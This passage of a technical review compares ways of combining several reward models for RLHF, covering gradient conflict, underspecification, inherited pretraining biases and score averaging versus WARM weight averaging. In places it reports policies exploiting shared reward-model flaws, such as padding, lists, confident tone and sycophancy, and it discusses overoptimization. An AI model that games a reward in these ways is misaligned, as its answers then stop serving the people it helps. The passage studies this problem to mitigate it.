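The gains are small. On a tool-calling task that rewarded correctness and longer reasoning, the hard filter raised accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points over the better of GRPO and GDPO on three language models, but the standard deviations between runs were 1.6 to 5 points. In a more direct test, Liu, Liu and colleagues trained one policy on the less conflicted half of the answers to each prompt and another on the more conflicted half. The first reached 61.8% and the second 60.7%, against 61.6% for GDPO on all the answers. This order is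 consistent with policies learning less from conflicted answers, but GDPO's own results varied by about 2 points between runs.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, combine gradients instead of advantages. They compute a separate gradient for each reward and then use one of two rules:

- If the cosine is zero or positive, they shift the sum partway towards a mix in which the longer gradient dominates less, and keep the sum's length.
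- If the cosine is negative, they remove from each gradient the part that points against the other. In maths, where correctness has priority over brevity, only the brevity gradient gives way.

They switched the two rules on and off separately, with three training runs for each version.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Maths accuracy |
|--|--|--|--|
| Both rules | 5.589 | 6.904 | 66.66% |
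| Balancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 | 65.46% |
| Conflict rule only | 5.212 | 6.710 | 66.15% |
| Plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 | 66.04% |

For helpfulness and harmlessness, nearly all of the improvement comes from balancing gradients that already agree, and the conflict rule rarely applied. With the plain sum, Fang and colleagues recorded no conflicts in 100 training steps, and the average cosine between the gradients was still 0.52 in the last third. With both balancing and the conflict rule on, conflicts appeared only after step 66 and affected 19% of the updates from then on. In maths, the conflict rule added 1.2 points with balancing on but only 0.1 with it off, and balancing alone did slightly worse than the plain sum.

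*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models that both interpret and generate images. When two gradients are nearly at right angles, removing the opposing part changes almost nothing, and the longer gradient still dominates the update.

Fang and colleagues also retested GD²PO's hard filter, and it performed about as well as GDPO, scoring 5.168 against 5.174 for helpfulness and 6.458 against 6.435 for harmlessness. That fits their finding that the gradients rarely conflict. Liu, Liu and colleagues did find that helpfulness and harmlessness scores conflicted on individual answers throughout training, but a gradient averages over many answers, so two rewards can often conflict on single answers and still push the policy in broadly the same direction.

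### Reward models with the same goal

The rewards in these studies stand for different goals, such as helpfulness and safety, which can require different answers, while the claim about averaging concerns several models of one goal. The same algebra applies to both, including the stretching of small differences left after averaging, because it doesn't depend on what the scores measure. But models fitted to the same human comparisons should conflict less than a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model, and even those two mostly agreed in Fang and colleagues' runs. The failure that Li and colleagues describe could still occur if one model mostly rewarded a confident tone and another mostly rewarded accuracy, since tone is easier to learn.

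Remedies for one case don't fully suit the other either. When the models score different goals, discarding an answer with conflicting scores loses information about a real trade-off. If they all score the same goal, at least one model is wrong about the gap between the answers, and a smaller update is reasonable because we don't know which. Leaving out the division makes the update smaller without filtering out answers, and a penalty for disagreement can do the same.

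Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of gradient conflict between reward models trained for the same goal. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports how much ten such models' scores differ, but those differences include the models' offsets, and subtracting the group mean removes those offsets.

The nearest evidence on internal paths comes from video generation. *Reward Lightning* (2026) measured the cosine between the gradients of a human-preference reward and an adversarial loss, which pushes generated videos to resemble reference ones. Averaged over 1,000 training steps, the cosine was −0.14 when the reward model worked on pixels, −0.06 when it had a separate backbone (the main body of the network), and 0.41 when both signals came from a shared backbone. The gradients conflicted more when the signals did not share a backbone, as the claim would predict,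 but the two signals also had different aims.

A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train several reward models on the same comparisons, score the same groups of answers with each, and compute the correlations between the models' scores within each group. They could also compute full gradients for a sample of prompts. They would need to repeat this as the policy changes, since the conflicts that Fang and colleagues recorded all came in the last third of training.

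## Why equally accurate reward models disagree, and whether their average suffers

Reward models trained for the same goal can push a policy toward different behavior only if they score some of its answers differently. This can happen because even a hundred thousand comparisons don't determine how to score every possible answer. Many scoring rules fit the comparisons about equally well, and small details of training determine which rule a model learns. Researchers call this underspecification. The rules give similar results on answers like those in the training data but can differ on new ones.

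### A coin by the right-hand wall

A well-known example is a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin is at the far right. One reward model might learn to give 1 point for touching the coin, and another to give 1 point for reaching the right-hand wall. Both are perfectly accurate on levels like these, so testing on them can't distinguish the two models.

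Suppose a new level has the coin in the middle, and the mean of the two models' scores is 0.5 for taking the coin and stopping, 0.5 for jumping over it and running to the wall, and 1 for doing both. An agent that maximizes the mean takes the coin and then runs to the wall, so the designers get the behaviour they wanted plus an unnecessary run. If they had picked one of the two models at random, they would have had a 50% chance of an agent with no reason to touch the coin.

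The mean is less helpful if the level ends as soon as the character touches the coin, because the two remaining outcomes tie at 0.5 and a tiny error in either model decides between them. If four of five models had learned the wall rule, the mean would be 0.8 for the wall and 0.2 for the coin. The agent would always run to the wall, whereas a model picked at random would correctly favour the coin one time in five. If three of the five had learned the coin rule, the mean would always favour the coin, and a random pick would do so only 60% of the time. Averaging therefore strengthens whichever rule most models have learned, much as it did with the skin-lesion images in Mattei and Garreau's test.

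*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) says that equally accurate models show predictive multiplicity when they give different predictions for the same input, and decision-basis multiplicity when they give the same prediction but rely on different features. The coin and wall models show only decision-basis multiplicity on the training levels, but moving the coin produces predictive multiplicity. A developer couldn't foresee this from the spread of the models' scores on the training levels, because that spread is zero. They would need new levels or some way to compare the networks internally.

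In text, features such as length, a confident tone and agreement with the user tend to coincide. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that deployed reward models rely on several such features at once, each of which carries some information about quality. For instance, people pick longer answers more often than shorter ones. A model that relies mostly on length and one that relies mostly on tone could rank a short, confident answer and a long, hesitant one in opposite orders.

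*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a gap in the data can affect a reward model, using a grid world with two rooms joined by a small doorway. The true reward is for staying in the inner room. An agent explored the world while a reward model learned from simulated comparisons of the agent's behaviour. The agent mostly stayed in the inner room, so the comparisons contained little about the outer one. McKinney and colleagues then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

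With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The reward models had given a few states in the outer room spuriously high rewards, and a new agent could settle there. When McKinney and colleagues used the mean of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original over 20 random seeds. The five models had no data to guide them in the outer room, so their rewards differed there, and averaging lowered the spuriously high ones. A grid world is far simpler than language, but in this case the disagreement caused by missing data made the mean a better guide than a single model.

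### Leanings inherited from the language model

A reward model starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of text, and what it learned from that text can affect its scores.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects by having ten leading open reward models score one-token answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 words and word fragments. The rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer. One developer had trained two models on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one favored variants of "Freedom". The choice of starting model accounted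 for 27% of the variance in how far the ten rankings differed.

A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), measures this leaning with word lists from psychology. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and another covers communion, ties to other people (love, family, friendship). The study used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing.

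The difference is medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations, and both groups of models had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring words. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models before any reward training. Llama gave relatively higher probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words, in both the instruction-tuned versions and the earlier pretrained ones. They also compared "Freedom" with "Love" in 21 pairings of a Llama model and a Gemma model. Llama leaned towards "Freedom" in all 21, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

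To see whether preference data can remove the difference, they trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then held steady. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second set. The gap was smaller when they used more data, but it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to largely offset it.

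That threshold may not hold elsewhere, since it comes from two value dimensions and two starting models. When Christian and colleagues added a third starting model, Alibaba's Qwen, its reward model leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap with either of the others. They also found a large gap between published Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The method used to train those models is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

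One-word answers to grand questions are also unlike most of what a policy writes. On ordinary answers, reward models built on different base models can agree closely if they share their preference data. *PoEM* (2026) used five small reward models, some built on Qwen and some on Llama, to predict the scores of a larger Llama-based model trained on the same comparisons. A weighted combination of the five explained 87% of the variance in the larger model's scores for answers to the same prompt, and the best single model explained 84%.

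Nine reward models from other developers did much worse at the same task. A weighted combination of them reached 55%, and the best single model reached 43%. Some of them were also considerably less accurate on a standard benchmark, so different training data may explain only part of the drop. In both cases the combination did better than its best member, and the margin was wider when the members were less alike. However, *PoEM* fitted the weights to the larger model's scores, whereas a plain mean weights every model equally. The larger model's scores are also only an estimate of quality.

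Averaging Llama-based and Gemma-based models would give a leaning somewhere between the two, whereas averaging five Llama-based models would keep Llama's. Reward models can also inherit a leaning toward text from their own model family. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models on answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. It found that each group of reward models ranked text from its own starting model, or that model's family, slightly higher than the other groups did. If a policy and all the members of an ensemble come from the same family, the members will share that leaning, and averaging won't remove it.

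### Looking inside reward models

All of this evidence comes from scores, but the claim about averages is about how models arrive at their scores, and very little work compares this directly. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, calls mechanistic evaluation of reward models "almost non-existent" and offers a software library for it. The paper also compares two open reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, both built on Llama models with 8 billion parameters. On a small diagnostic set, their accuracies were almost the same, at 93.5% and 94.2%.

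In a typical reward model, the last step multiplies the network's final internal state by a fixed set of weights. Since each layer adds its own output to that state, Nadaf can split a score exactly into the layers' contributions. The split also shows how early the gap between the scores of a preferred and a rejected answer develops. In Skywork-Reward, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network for all four kinds of comparison that Nadaf tried. In ArmoRM, it reached half its final size 64 to 78% of the way through, with much more variation from pair to pair. Skywork-Reward also used nearly the same components for every kind of comparison, while ArmoRM used partly different ones for helpfulness, safety and correctness.

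Two models with nearly equal accuracy seem to build their scores differently. But ArmoRM was designed to combine 19 separate objectives in a mixture that depends on the prompt, which could account for much of the contrast. A layer's contribution is also weak evidence of what causes a score. Nadaf took single components, replaced their activity on a preferred answer with their activity on the rejected one, and measured how far the score moved. The components with the largest contributions were not the ones whose replacement moved the score most. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 in Skywork-Reward and −0.03 in ArmoRM, on one pair of answers per category. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* gives a similar warning about measures of feature importance. Low overlap between two models' top features suggests that they decide on different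 grounds but doesn't prove it.

Nadaf also tested how superficial changes to an answer affect the models' scores. Skywork-Reward gave lower scores to more confident and more heavily formatted versions, ArmoRM gave them higher scores, and both strongly penalized flattery. Each test used only two pairs of texts, so the directions of these effects may not hold up. If they do, averaging would partly cancel the two models' errors on confidence and formatting. The scores would have to be rescaled first, though, because a preferred answer typically leads by 4 to 10 points in Skywork-Reward and by only 0.02 to 0.1 in ArmoRM.

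*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on superficial features. They tested five reward models, three of which came from the same training pipeline but had different starting models. For each problem in a set of school maths problems, they collected a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. A model that ignores length would pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

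None of the five did. An older model did no better than chance on the unpadded answers but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded, probably because their developers had curated the data to remove a preference for long answers.

Fein and colleagues then averaged each network's final internal states for padded answers, subtracted the average for unpadded ones, and treated the difference as the direction representing length. Removing that direction from the internal state before the last step shrank the length effect in both the older model and the newer ones. This is causal evidence that models can use a similar feature with opposite signs, and averaging such models would cancel some of the error.

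All five models, however, agreed on hedging. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an admission of doubt. When the correct answer included such an admission, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar agreement on flattery. For each of many prompts, it compared 64 answers that went along with a user's mistaken view with 64 that corrected it. Reward models with quite different architectures scored the agreeable answers higher on a similar share of prompts. Averaging such models keeps the error because they share it.

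### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the claim, before most of this work was done. They wanted to know at which stage of training chance differences between reward models arise, so they pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set their starting parameters and the sample of web text they learned from. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models. They did this at three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and judging whether a summary is faithful to a news article.

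The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% for Reddit summaries, 69.2% for assistant answers and 91.3% for faithfulness, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points.

The models still made different choices. Eisenstein and colleagues drew several answers from a policy and compared which one each reward model scored highest. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, this is how often two of them picked the same one:

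| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | By chance |
|--|--|--|--|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

When picking the best of 16 responses, reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time at every model size, both for summaries and for assistant answers. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often, so much of the difference arose before the models were trained on human comparisons.

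These figures can make the conflict look stronger than it is. Given only two summaries, models from different pretraining runs chose differently 22% of the time, while models with 71.4% accuracy could in principle differ on as many as 57% of pairs. With 64 summaries, several are likely to be nearly tied for first place, so a small difference in scores is enough to change the winner. The models also scored each other's picks well above average, even though they would mostly have chosen a different summary. When one of the large models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices an average of 2.21 points higher than a random summary. Models with other pretraining seeds scored the same choices 1.68 points higher, about three quarters as much.

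Disagreement grew during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and correlated the rankings that pairs of reward models gave them. The correlation fell as training went on, especially when the drift penalty was weak, and it was lower for models with different pretraining seeds. The models diverged as the policy moved away from the kind of text that people had compared, as expected from underspecification.

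### The averages did better than their members

If disagreement between reward models makes their average worse, averaging models with different pretraining seeds should work less well than averaging models that differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, which agree more. Eisenstein and colleagues built both kinds of ensemble, with five members each, and used them to choose the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers. They then used a larger reward model to judge how often the chosen response was better than one from the starting policy.

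| Task and size | Single model | Mean over fine-tuning seeds | Mean over pretraining seeds |
|--|--|--|--|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

In all six rows, the members that disagreed more gave the better average, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. This also supports Gleave and Irving (2022), who suspected that their ensembles did poorly because all the members shared the same pretrained model.

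The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the models it judged, so it may have made some of the same mistakes. For the largest models, Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons, as the judge. Single models again did significantly worse than both kinds of average. Averaging across pretraining seeds did better than averaging across fine-tuning seeds, and the difference was significant for summaries but not for assistant answers. These results compare the averages with a typical single model, so they don't show whether the mean would also have beaten the best of the five.

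Reinforcement learning optimizes the scores more strongly. For summaries, with the smallest reward models, weakening the drift penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the larger judge's average score by 1.39 points for policies trained on a single model, by 0.92 for the mean over fine-tuning seeds and by 0.45 for the mean over pretraining seeds. Averaging reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. When the penalty was strong, the three kinds of reward gave similar results because the policy hardly changed.

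Averaging helped only a little when the reward models scored summaries for faithfulness to news articles, and the choice of seeds made almost no difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models led the policy to write very short summaries, which contain fewer statements that could be wrong.

### Where agreement was the problem

Averaging failed to prevent several habits, including the short summaries. After reinforcement learning on the mean score of reward models with different pretraining seeds, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer and copied only slightly more than the ones they rejected. News summaries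 lost most of their length and many of their numbers.

Policies trained on the individual members developed much the same habits. When policies were trained on single members, the share of lists reached about 50% for three of the five. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the members all score these features as improvements, so the mean does too. The lists are a case of underspecification, because the comparisons contained no evidence that people liked them. The models had to extrapolate from answers with few lists to answers full of them, and they did so in the same direction despite their different seeds. Averaging failed here because the members agreed where all of them were wrong, whereas the claim is that averaging fails because members disagree.

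Nobody examined the internals of these 25 models, so we don't know how differently they compute their scores. They had the same architecture and learned from samples of the same web text and from the same comparisons. Averaging models with different architectures or different kinds of training data would be a harder test.

### Members that differ by more than a seed

Averages across different starting models have also done well on benchmarks. *BaseReward* (2025) combines reward models that score answers about images and text and are built on two different vision-language models. No single model averaged above 81.0% on the image benchmarks, but several ensembles did. Adding a model that differed more from the others raised average accuracy on text-only benchmarks from 80.7% to 82.7%.

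The effect of averaging changes when the models are not equally accurate. *CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged the normalized scores of three reward models and tested them on two sets of human comparisons. The first set came from LM-Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots.

| Comparisons | Three single models | Average of the three accuracies | Accuracy of the mean score |
|--|--|--|--|
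| LM-Arena | 48.6%, 54.6%, 60.4% | 54.5% | 56.5% |
| Second set | 55.8%, 55.1%, 60.2% | 57.0% | 58.9% |

The mean score was about two points more accurate than the typical member but clearly less accurate than the best one. A developer who had tested the three models beforehand would have done better to use the best one alone. Giving equal weight to two much weaker models is enough to explain why the mean fell short of the best model, without any clash between internal paths.

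Zhang and colleagues believe that a single score per model discards too much information. Their method takes each model's internal state just before the score, splits it into a part shared by all the models and a part specific to each, and learns from human comparisons how to combine these parts. It reached 68.0% on LM-Arena and 61.7% on the second set. A similar add-on for the best model alone, trained on the same comparisons, reached 66.8% and 61.2%, so the other two models added only 1.2 and 0.5 points. Most of the improvement over the mean therefore came from learning from new comparisons rather than from recovering information that averaging loses.

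The most varied members are those in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, which trains simulated robots and vehicles. It uses six kinds of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two stretches of behaviour
- demonstrations by an expert
- corrections that improve on what the agent did
- descriptions, which give a score to a whole cluster of similar situations
- comparisons between two such descriptions

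A program generated all the feedback from a known true reward. Each of the six reward models learned from about 10,000 pieces of one kind of feedback, and the agents then trained on the average of the six models' scores.

In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot learns to run, agents trained on the mean did as well as those trained on the best single kind of feedback, and clearly better than the average for single kinds. Averaging is therefore a good choice for a developer who doesn't know in advance which kind will work best. In Walker2d, where a robot learns to walk upright, agents trained on the mean did no better than the average for single kinds, and in part worse. Such a result counts most against averaging, because a model picked at random could be expected to do as well or better.

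It's unclear what went wrong in Walker2d. The models trained on demonstrations and corrections may be responsible, because their scores correlated less with the true reward than the others' did. Their data show what an expert does and reflect the true reward only indirectly. But agents' performance didn't always match how well the learned reward correlated with the true one. In a task with a simulated humanoid, agents trained on demonstrations came close to the expert's performance despite a poor correlation. Agents in a four-legged robot task fell short even though the learned reward tracked the true one closely. Differences in scale between the six models may also have contributed. In preliminary tests, selected combinations of feedback types did better than all six together, so the Walker2d result may depend on which models were averaged.

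## Averaging scores compared with averaging weights

Averaging scores combines only the models' outputs, whereas averaging weights mixes their internal computations. So if two reward models give every answer the same score but compute it differently, averaging their weights can produce a useless model.

### How WARM works

WARM, short for "weight averaged reward models", was the first method to average the weights of reward models. Ramé and colleagues developed it with small versions of Google's PaLM language model, which learned to score summaries of Reddit posts. The procedure has three steps:

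1. Take one pretrained language model, fine-tune it on good summaries and add a scoring layer. Train that layer alone at first, so that every run starts with the same one.
2. Fine-tune several copies on the same comparisons, with slight variations. The copies see the examples in different orders and use different learning rates and dropout rates (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training).
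3. Average each parameter over the M copies, φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M, and use the resulting network as the reward model.

In some experiments, the copies also started from different points in the summary training, such as after 8,000 or 12,000 steps. The copies need to differ because averaging identical ones would change nothing, but if they differ too much, their average may no longer be a working network. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging several checkpoints from a single run, which takes less compute. This worked less well because early checkpoints were less accurate and late ones were too similar.

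### Why the weights have to be compatible

Weight averaging can fail even when two networks compute the same score, as a constructed example shows. Each network has one input, x, and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the score is a weighted sum of the two outputs. Network A has input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and −1, so its score equals x. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, with input weights −1 and 1 and output weights −1 and 1, so its score also equals x. The mean of the two scores is x, but the mean of every weight is 0, so the weight-averaged network gives every input a score of 0.

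Networks trained from scratch have no reason to put matching neurons in matching places. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the consequences for networks that classify images. They trained two copies from the same random starting weights, with the training images in different orders, and then tested networks along the straight line between the two results:

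(1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂, with λ between 0 and 1.

The error barrier between two networks is the highest error along the straight line between their weights, minus the average error of the two endpoints. The networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. For all but the smallest network, the error rose to the level of random guessing somewhere along the line, even though both endpoints worked well.

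The barrier disappeared if the copies first shared a short period of training, 3% of the total for a small network and 20% for a larger one. Reward models built on the same language model share a very long period of training, which explains why WARM can average them. Ramé and colleagues tested whether such averaging works by checking that interpolating between the weights of two reward models gave a network at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of their accuracies.

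Shared pretraining isn't always enough, though. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied many copies of BERT, a Google language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the classification layer, and they did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. Yet they fell into two clusters, with barriers between models from different clusters. Harder test sentences showed that one cluster relied mostly on whether the two sentences used the same words, so it might accept that "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat". The other relied on sentence structure. WARM starts every run with the same classification layer, which removes one of the two differences between these runs.

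Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, created such a difference on purpose. They trained some networks on ordinary photos and others on photos with a small box whose position revealed the correct label. The second group relied on the box and did much worse when its position was random. They found no barrier-free straight line between the two kinds of network, even after reordering the neurons to match as well as possible, though they found curved paths. They conclude that if no such line connects two networks after reordering, the networks use different features. But the absence of a barrier doesn't prove that two networks work alike. Language models also have attention layers, which allow further rearrangements that leave the output unchanged. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) studies what these mean for linear connectivity.

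Different internal paths can therefore spoil weight averaging but not score averaging, which runs every member intact and works even if the members have different architectures. This is an advantage because, in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the best score averages came from members with different pretraining runs, whose weights developers usually can't average.

### When the two averages nearly coincide

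If fine-tuning moves the parameters only slightly from a common starting point φ₀, each member's score is approximately

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ₀) + ∇r(φ₀) · (φᵢ − φ₀).

This approximation is linear in the parameters, so averaging the parameters gives the same result as averaging the scores. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) calculated what the approximation omits for a two-layer network in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. The two averages differ mainly in terms that multiply a change in the first layer by a change in the second.

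For reward models trained on clean labels, averaging scores and averaging weights gave almost the same accuracy. Ramé and colleagues compared the two methods on 92,000 pairs of summaries written by language models other than those used for the training data. In their plots for pairs of reward models, every accuracy lies between about 75.8% and 76.5%, and the curves for the two methods almost overlap. Both averages were slightly more accurate than the individual models.

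### Shares and squared shares

To explain the remaining difference, Ramé and colleagues adapt a simplified model from Lin and colleagues. Suppose an answer has several features that can indicate its quality, and let y be 1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one. Each run learns feature j with probability p_j, and f_j is 1 if the run learns it and 0 if it doesn't. Different runs learn different features because the training data allow several solutions, as with the coin and the wall.

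The first layer passes on the features that the run has learned, and the second layer holds a matching weight for each of them. Feature j therefore contributes to the score only through the product of two factors, one from each layer:

r = y · Σ f_j · f_j · s_j = y · Σ f_j · s_j.

Here s_j is the strength of the feature. Within a single run, the second factor makes no difference, since 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1.

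Score averaging takes the mean of r over many runs. The mean of f_j is p_j, so the result is

y · Σ p_j · s_j.

Weight averaging takes the mean of each layer separately before multiplying. Each of the two factors becomes p_j, and the result is

y · Σ p_j² · s_j.

A feature that half the runs learn counts at 50% of its strength in a score average but at 25% in a weight average, because a half-strength signal from the first layer is multiplied by a half-strength weight in the second. A feature that 90% of the runs learn counts at 90% in a score average and 81% in a weight average.

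The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- The features are orthogonal, so one feature never activates another's weight.
- Each answer is a simple collection of features with very little noise.
- A run learns a feature completely or not at all, and it has unlimited data for fitting the second layer.
- The network has two layers. Ramé and colleagues expect p_j to the power L for a network with L layers.
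- The number of members is infinite. With a finite number, the formulas still hold if p_j is the share of members that learned the feature.

Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly, so the formulas can suggest which features each method favours but can't predict the size of the effect.

### Two cases where the averages disagree

In both constructed cases below, the reward models have learned one useful feature and one misleading one. The misleading feature correlated with high quality in the training data but correlates with low quality in the new data, so it now lowers the score of a good answer. The average is right if it gives the good answer a positive score.

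| Useful feature | Misleading feature | Score averaging | Weight averaging |
|--|--|--|--|
| p = 0.9, strength 1 | p = 0.6, strength 2 | 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 (wrong) | 0.81 − 0.72 = 0.09 (right) |
| p = 0.3, strength 4 | p = 0.9, strength 1 | 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 (right) | 0.36 − 0.81 = −0.45 (wrong) |

In the first case, nearly all runs learn the useful feature, and squaring the shares reduces the misleading feature's share more. In the second, few runs learn the useful feature, and squaring cuts its share from 0.3 to 0.09. Averaging weights instead of scores multiplies the ratio of useful to misleading contributions by the ratio of the probabilities that a run learns each feature. That factor is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in the first case and 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 in the second.

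Weight averaging keeps what the runs have in common, whether or not it is correct. This helps if most runs score good summaries highly and each makes different errors, but it hurts if most runs reward a confident tone and only a few penalize factual errors. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies mostly on the length of a summary, WARM probably will too.

Averaging scores can preserve a strong signal from a minority of runs. If runs learn the two features independently in the second case, only 30% of them score the good answer above zero. The mean is still above zero because those runs give the answer 3 or 4 points, while the others give it −1.

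### Members that are misled in different ways

Lin and colleagues mainly study image classifiers, and their results are also evidence about score averaging. Their example is a brown dog standing on grass. One model has learned that cows stand on grass and gives the labels dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Another has learned that camels have brown fur and gives the same labels 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both models are wrong, but their mean scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the average correctly picks dog.

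With best-of-n and three or more answers, two reward models could each choose a different bad answer while their average chooses a good one. This can't happen with only two answers, because if both models prefer the same answer, so does their average. The models have to disagree about which bad answer is best, so the average works here because they compute their scores differently internally.

To test the idea, Lin and colleagues added 32 coloured patches to images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the colour of each patch matched the digit, but in the test images it often did not. At one mismatch rate, two networks had accuracies of 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their scores raised accuracy to 78.6%. In a separate run with 16 networks, averaging gave 86.8%. They then repeated the experiment with a single coloured feature, which every network learned. A single network and the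 average of 16 both had an accuracy of 37.4%. Averaging scores therefore improved accuracy when the networks relied on different misleading features, but not when they all relied on the same one.

In Lin and colleagues' theory, weight averaging does better than score averaging when the members share enough of the useful features and few of the misleading ones. They conjecture that this is common, since there are many ways to be misled. Their evidence comes from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and a copy of it fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos. Averaging the two models' weights worked better than averaging their outputs on unusual versions of the ImageNet categories, which both models had learned to recognize. It worked no better on photos of places, cars, textures and food, which the fine-tuning had taught the second model little about. The pattern fits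 the theory, although nobody measured which features the two models shared.

Scale was also a problem in these experiments. The fine-tuned model was overconfident, which gave it too much influence on the weight average. On one difficult test set it was right 37% of the time but assigned its answers an average probability above 70%. When averaging scores, a developer could correct for this by dividing the overconfident model's outputs by a constant. When averaging weights, dividing the weights of its last layer did almost nothing, because the excess scale was spread through the whole network. Shrinking all of its weights raised the average accuracy over five test sets from 63.0% to 64.1%, and training it to be less confident instead raised the accuracy to 64.9%.

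### Swapped labels

The advantage of weight averaging for reward models should be clearest when the training data contain random errors. Each run memorizes some of these errors, but not all runs memorize the same ones. The features involved therefore have a low p, and squaring suppresses them.

Ramé and colleagues created such errors by swapping the preferred and rejected summaries in 25% of the training pairs. They then compared the two kinds of average on four sets of comparisons:

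- On the swapped training pairs, weight averaging reproduced clearly fewer of the wrong labels. For one pair of reward models, both averages reproduced between about 45% and 49%.
- On the correct training pairs, weight averaging was slightly less accurate.
- On new summaries similar to the training data, it was as accurate or slightly more so.
- On summaries from other language models, it was more accurate.

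The last advantage is modest in Ramé and colleagues' plots, though they describe it as large. For the same pair of models, every accuracy on these summaries is between about 70.8% and 71.6%. Over many pairs, weight averaging gained at most about two points on any set of comparisons, but reproduced up to about six points fewer of the swapped labels.

The results support the idea that weight averaging memorizes less, but they don't directly confirm the squared probabilities, since Ramé and colleagues did not measure which features each run had learned. Random swaps are also the most favourable kind of error for the method. If labellers consistently preferred longer summaries, nearly every run would learn that preference, and squaring the probability would hardly reduce it.

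### Choosing and writing summaries

A small gain in accuracy can still matter once a policy starts to exploit the reward model. Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models on clean labels, ranked them by accuracy on summaries from other language models, and built WARM from the best two, six or ten. Their score average used only the best two, because running more models during training would have taken too much computation.

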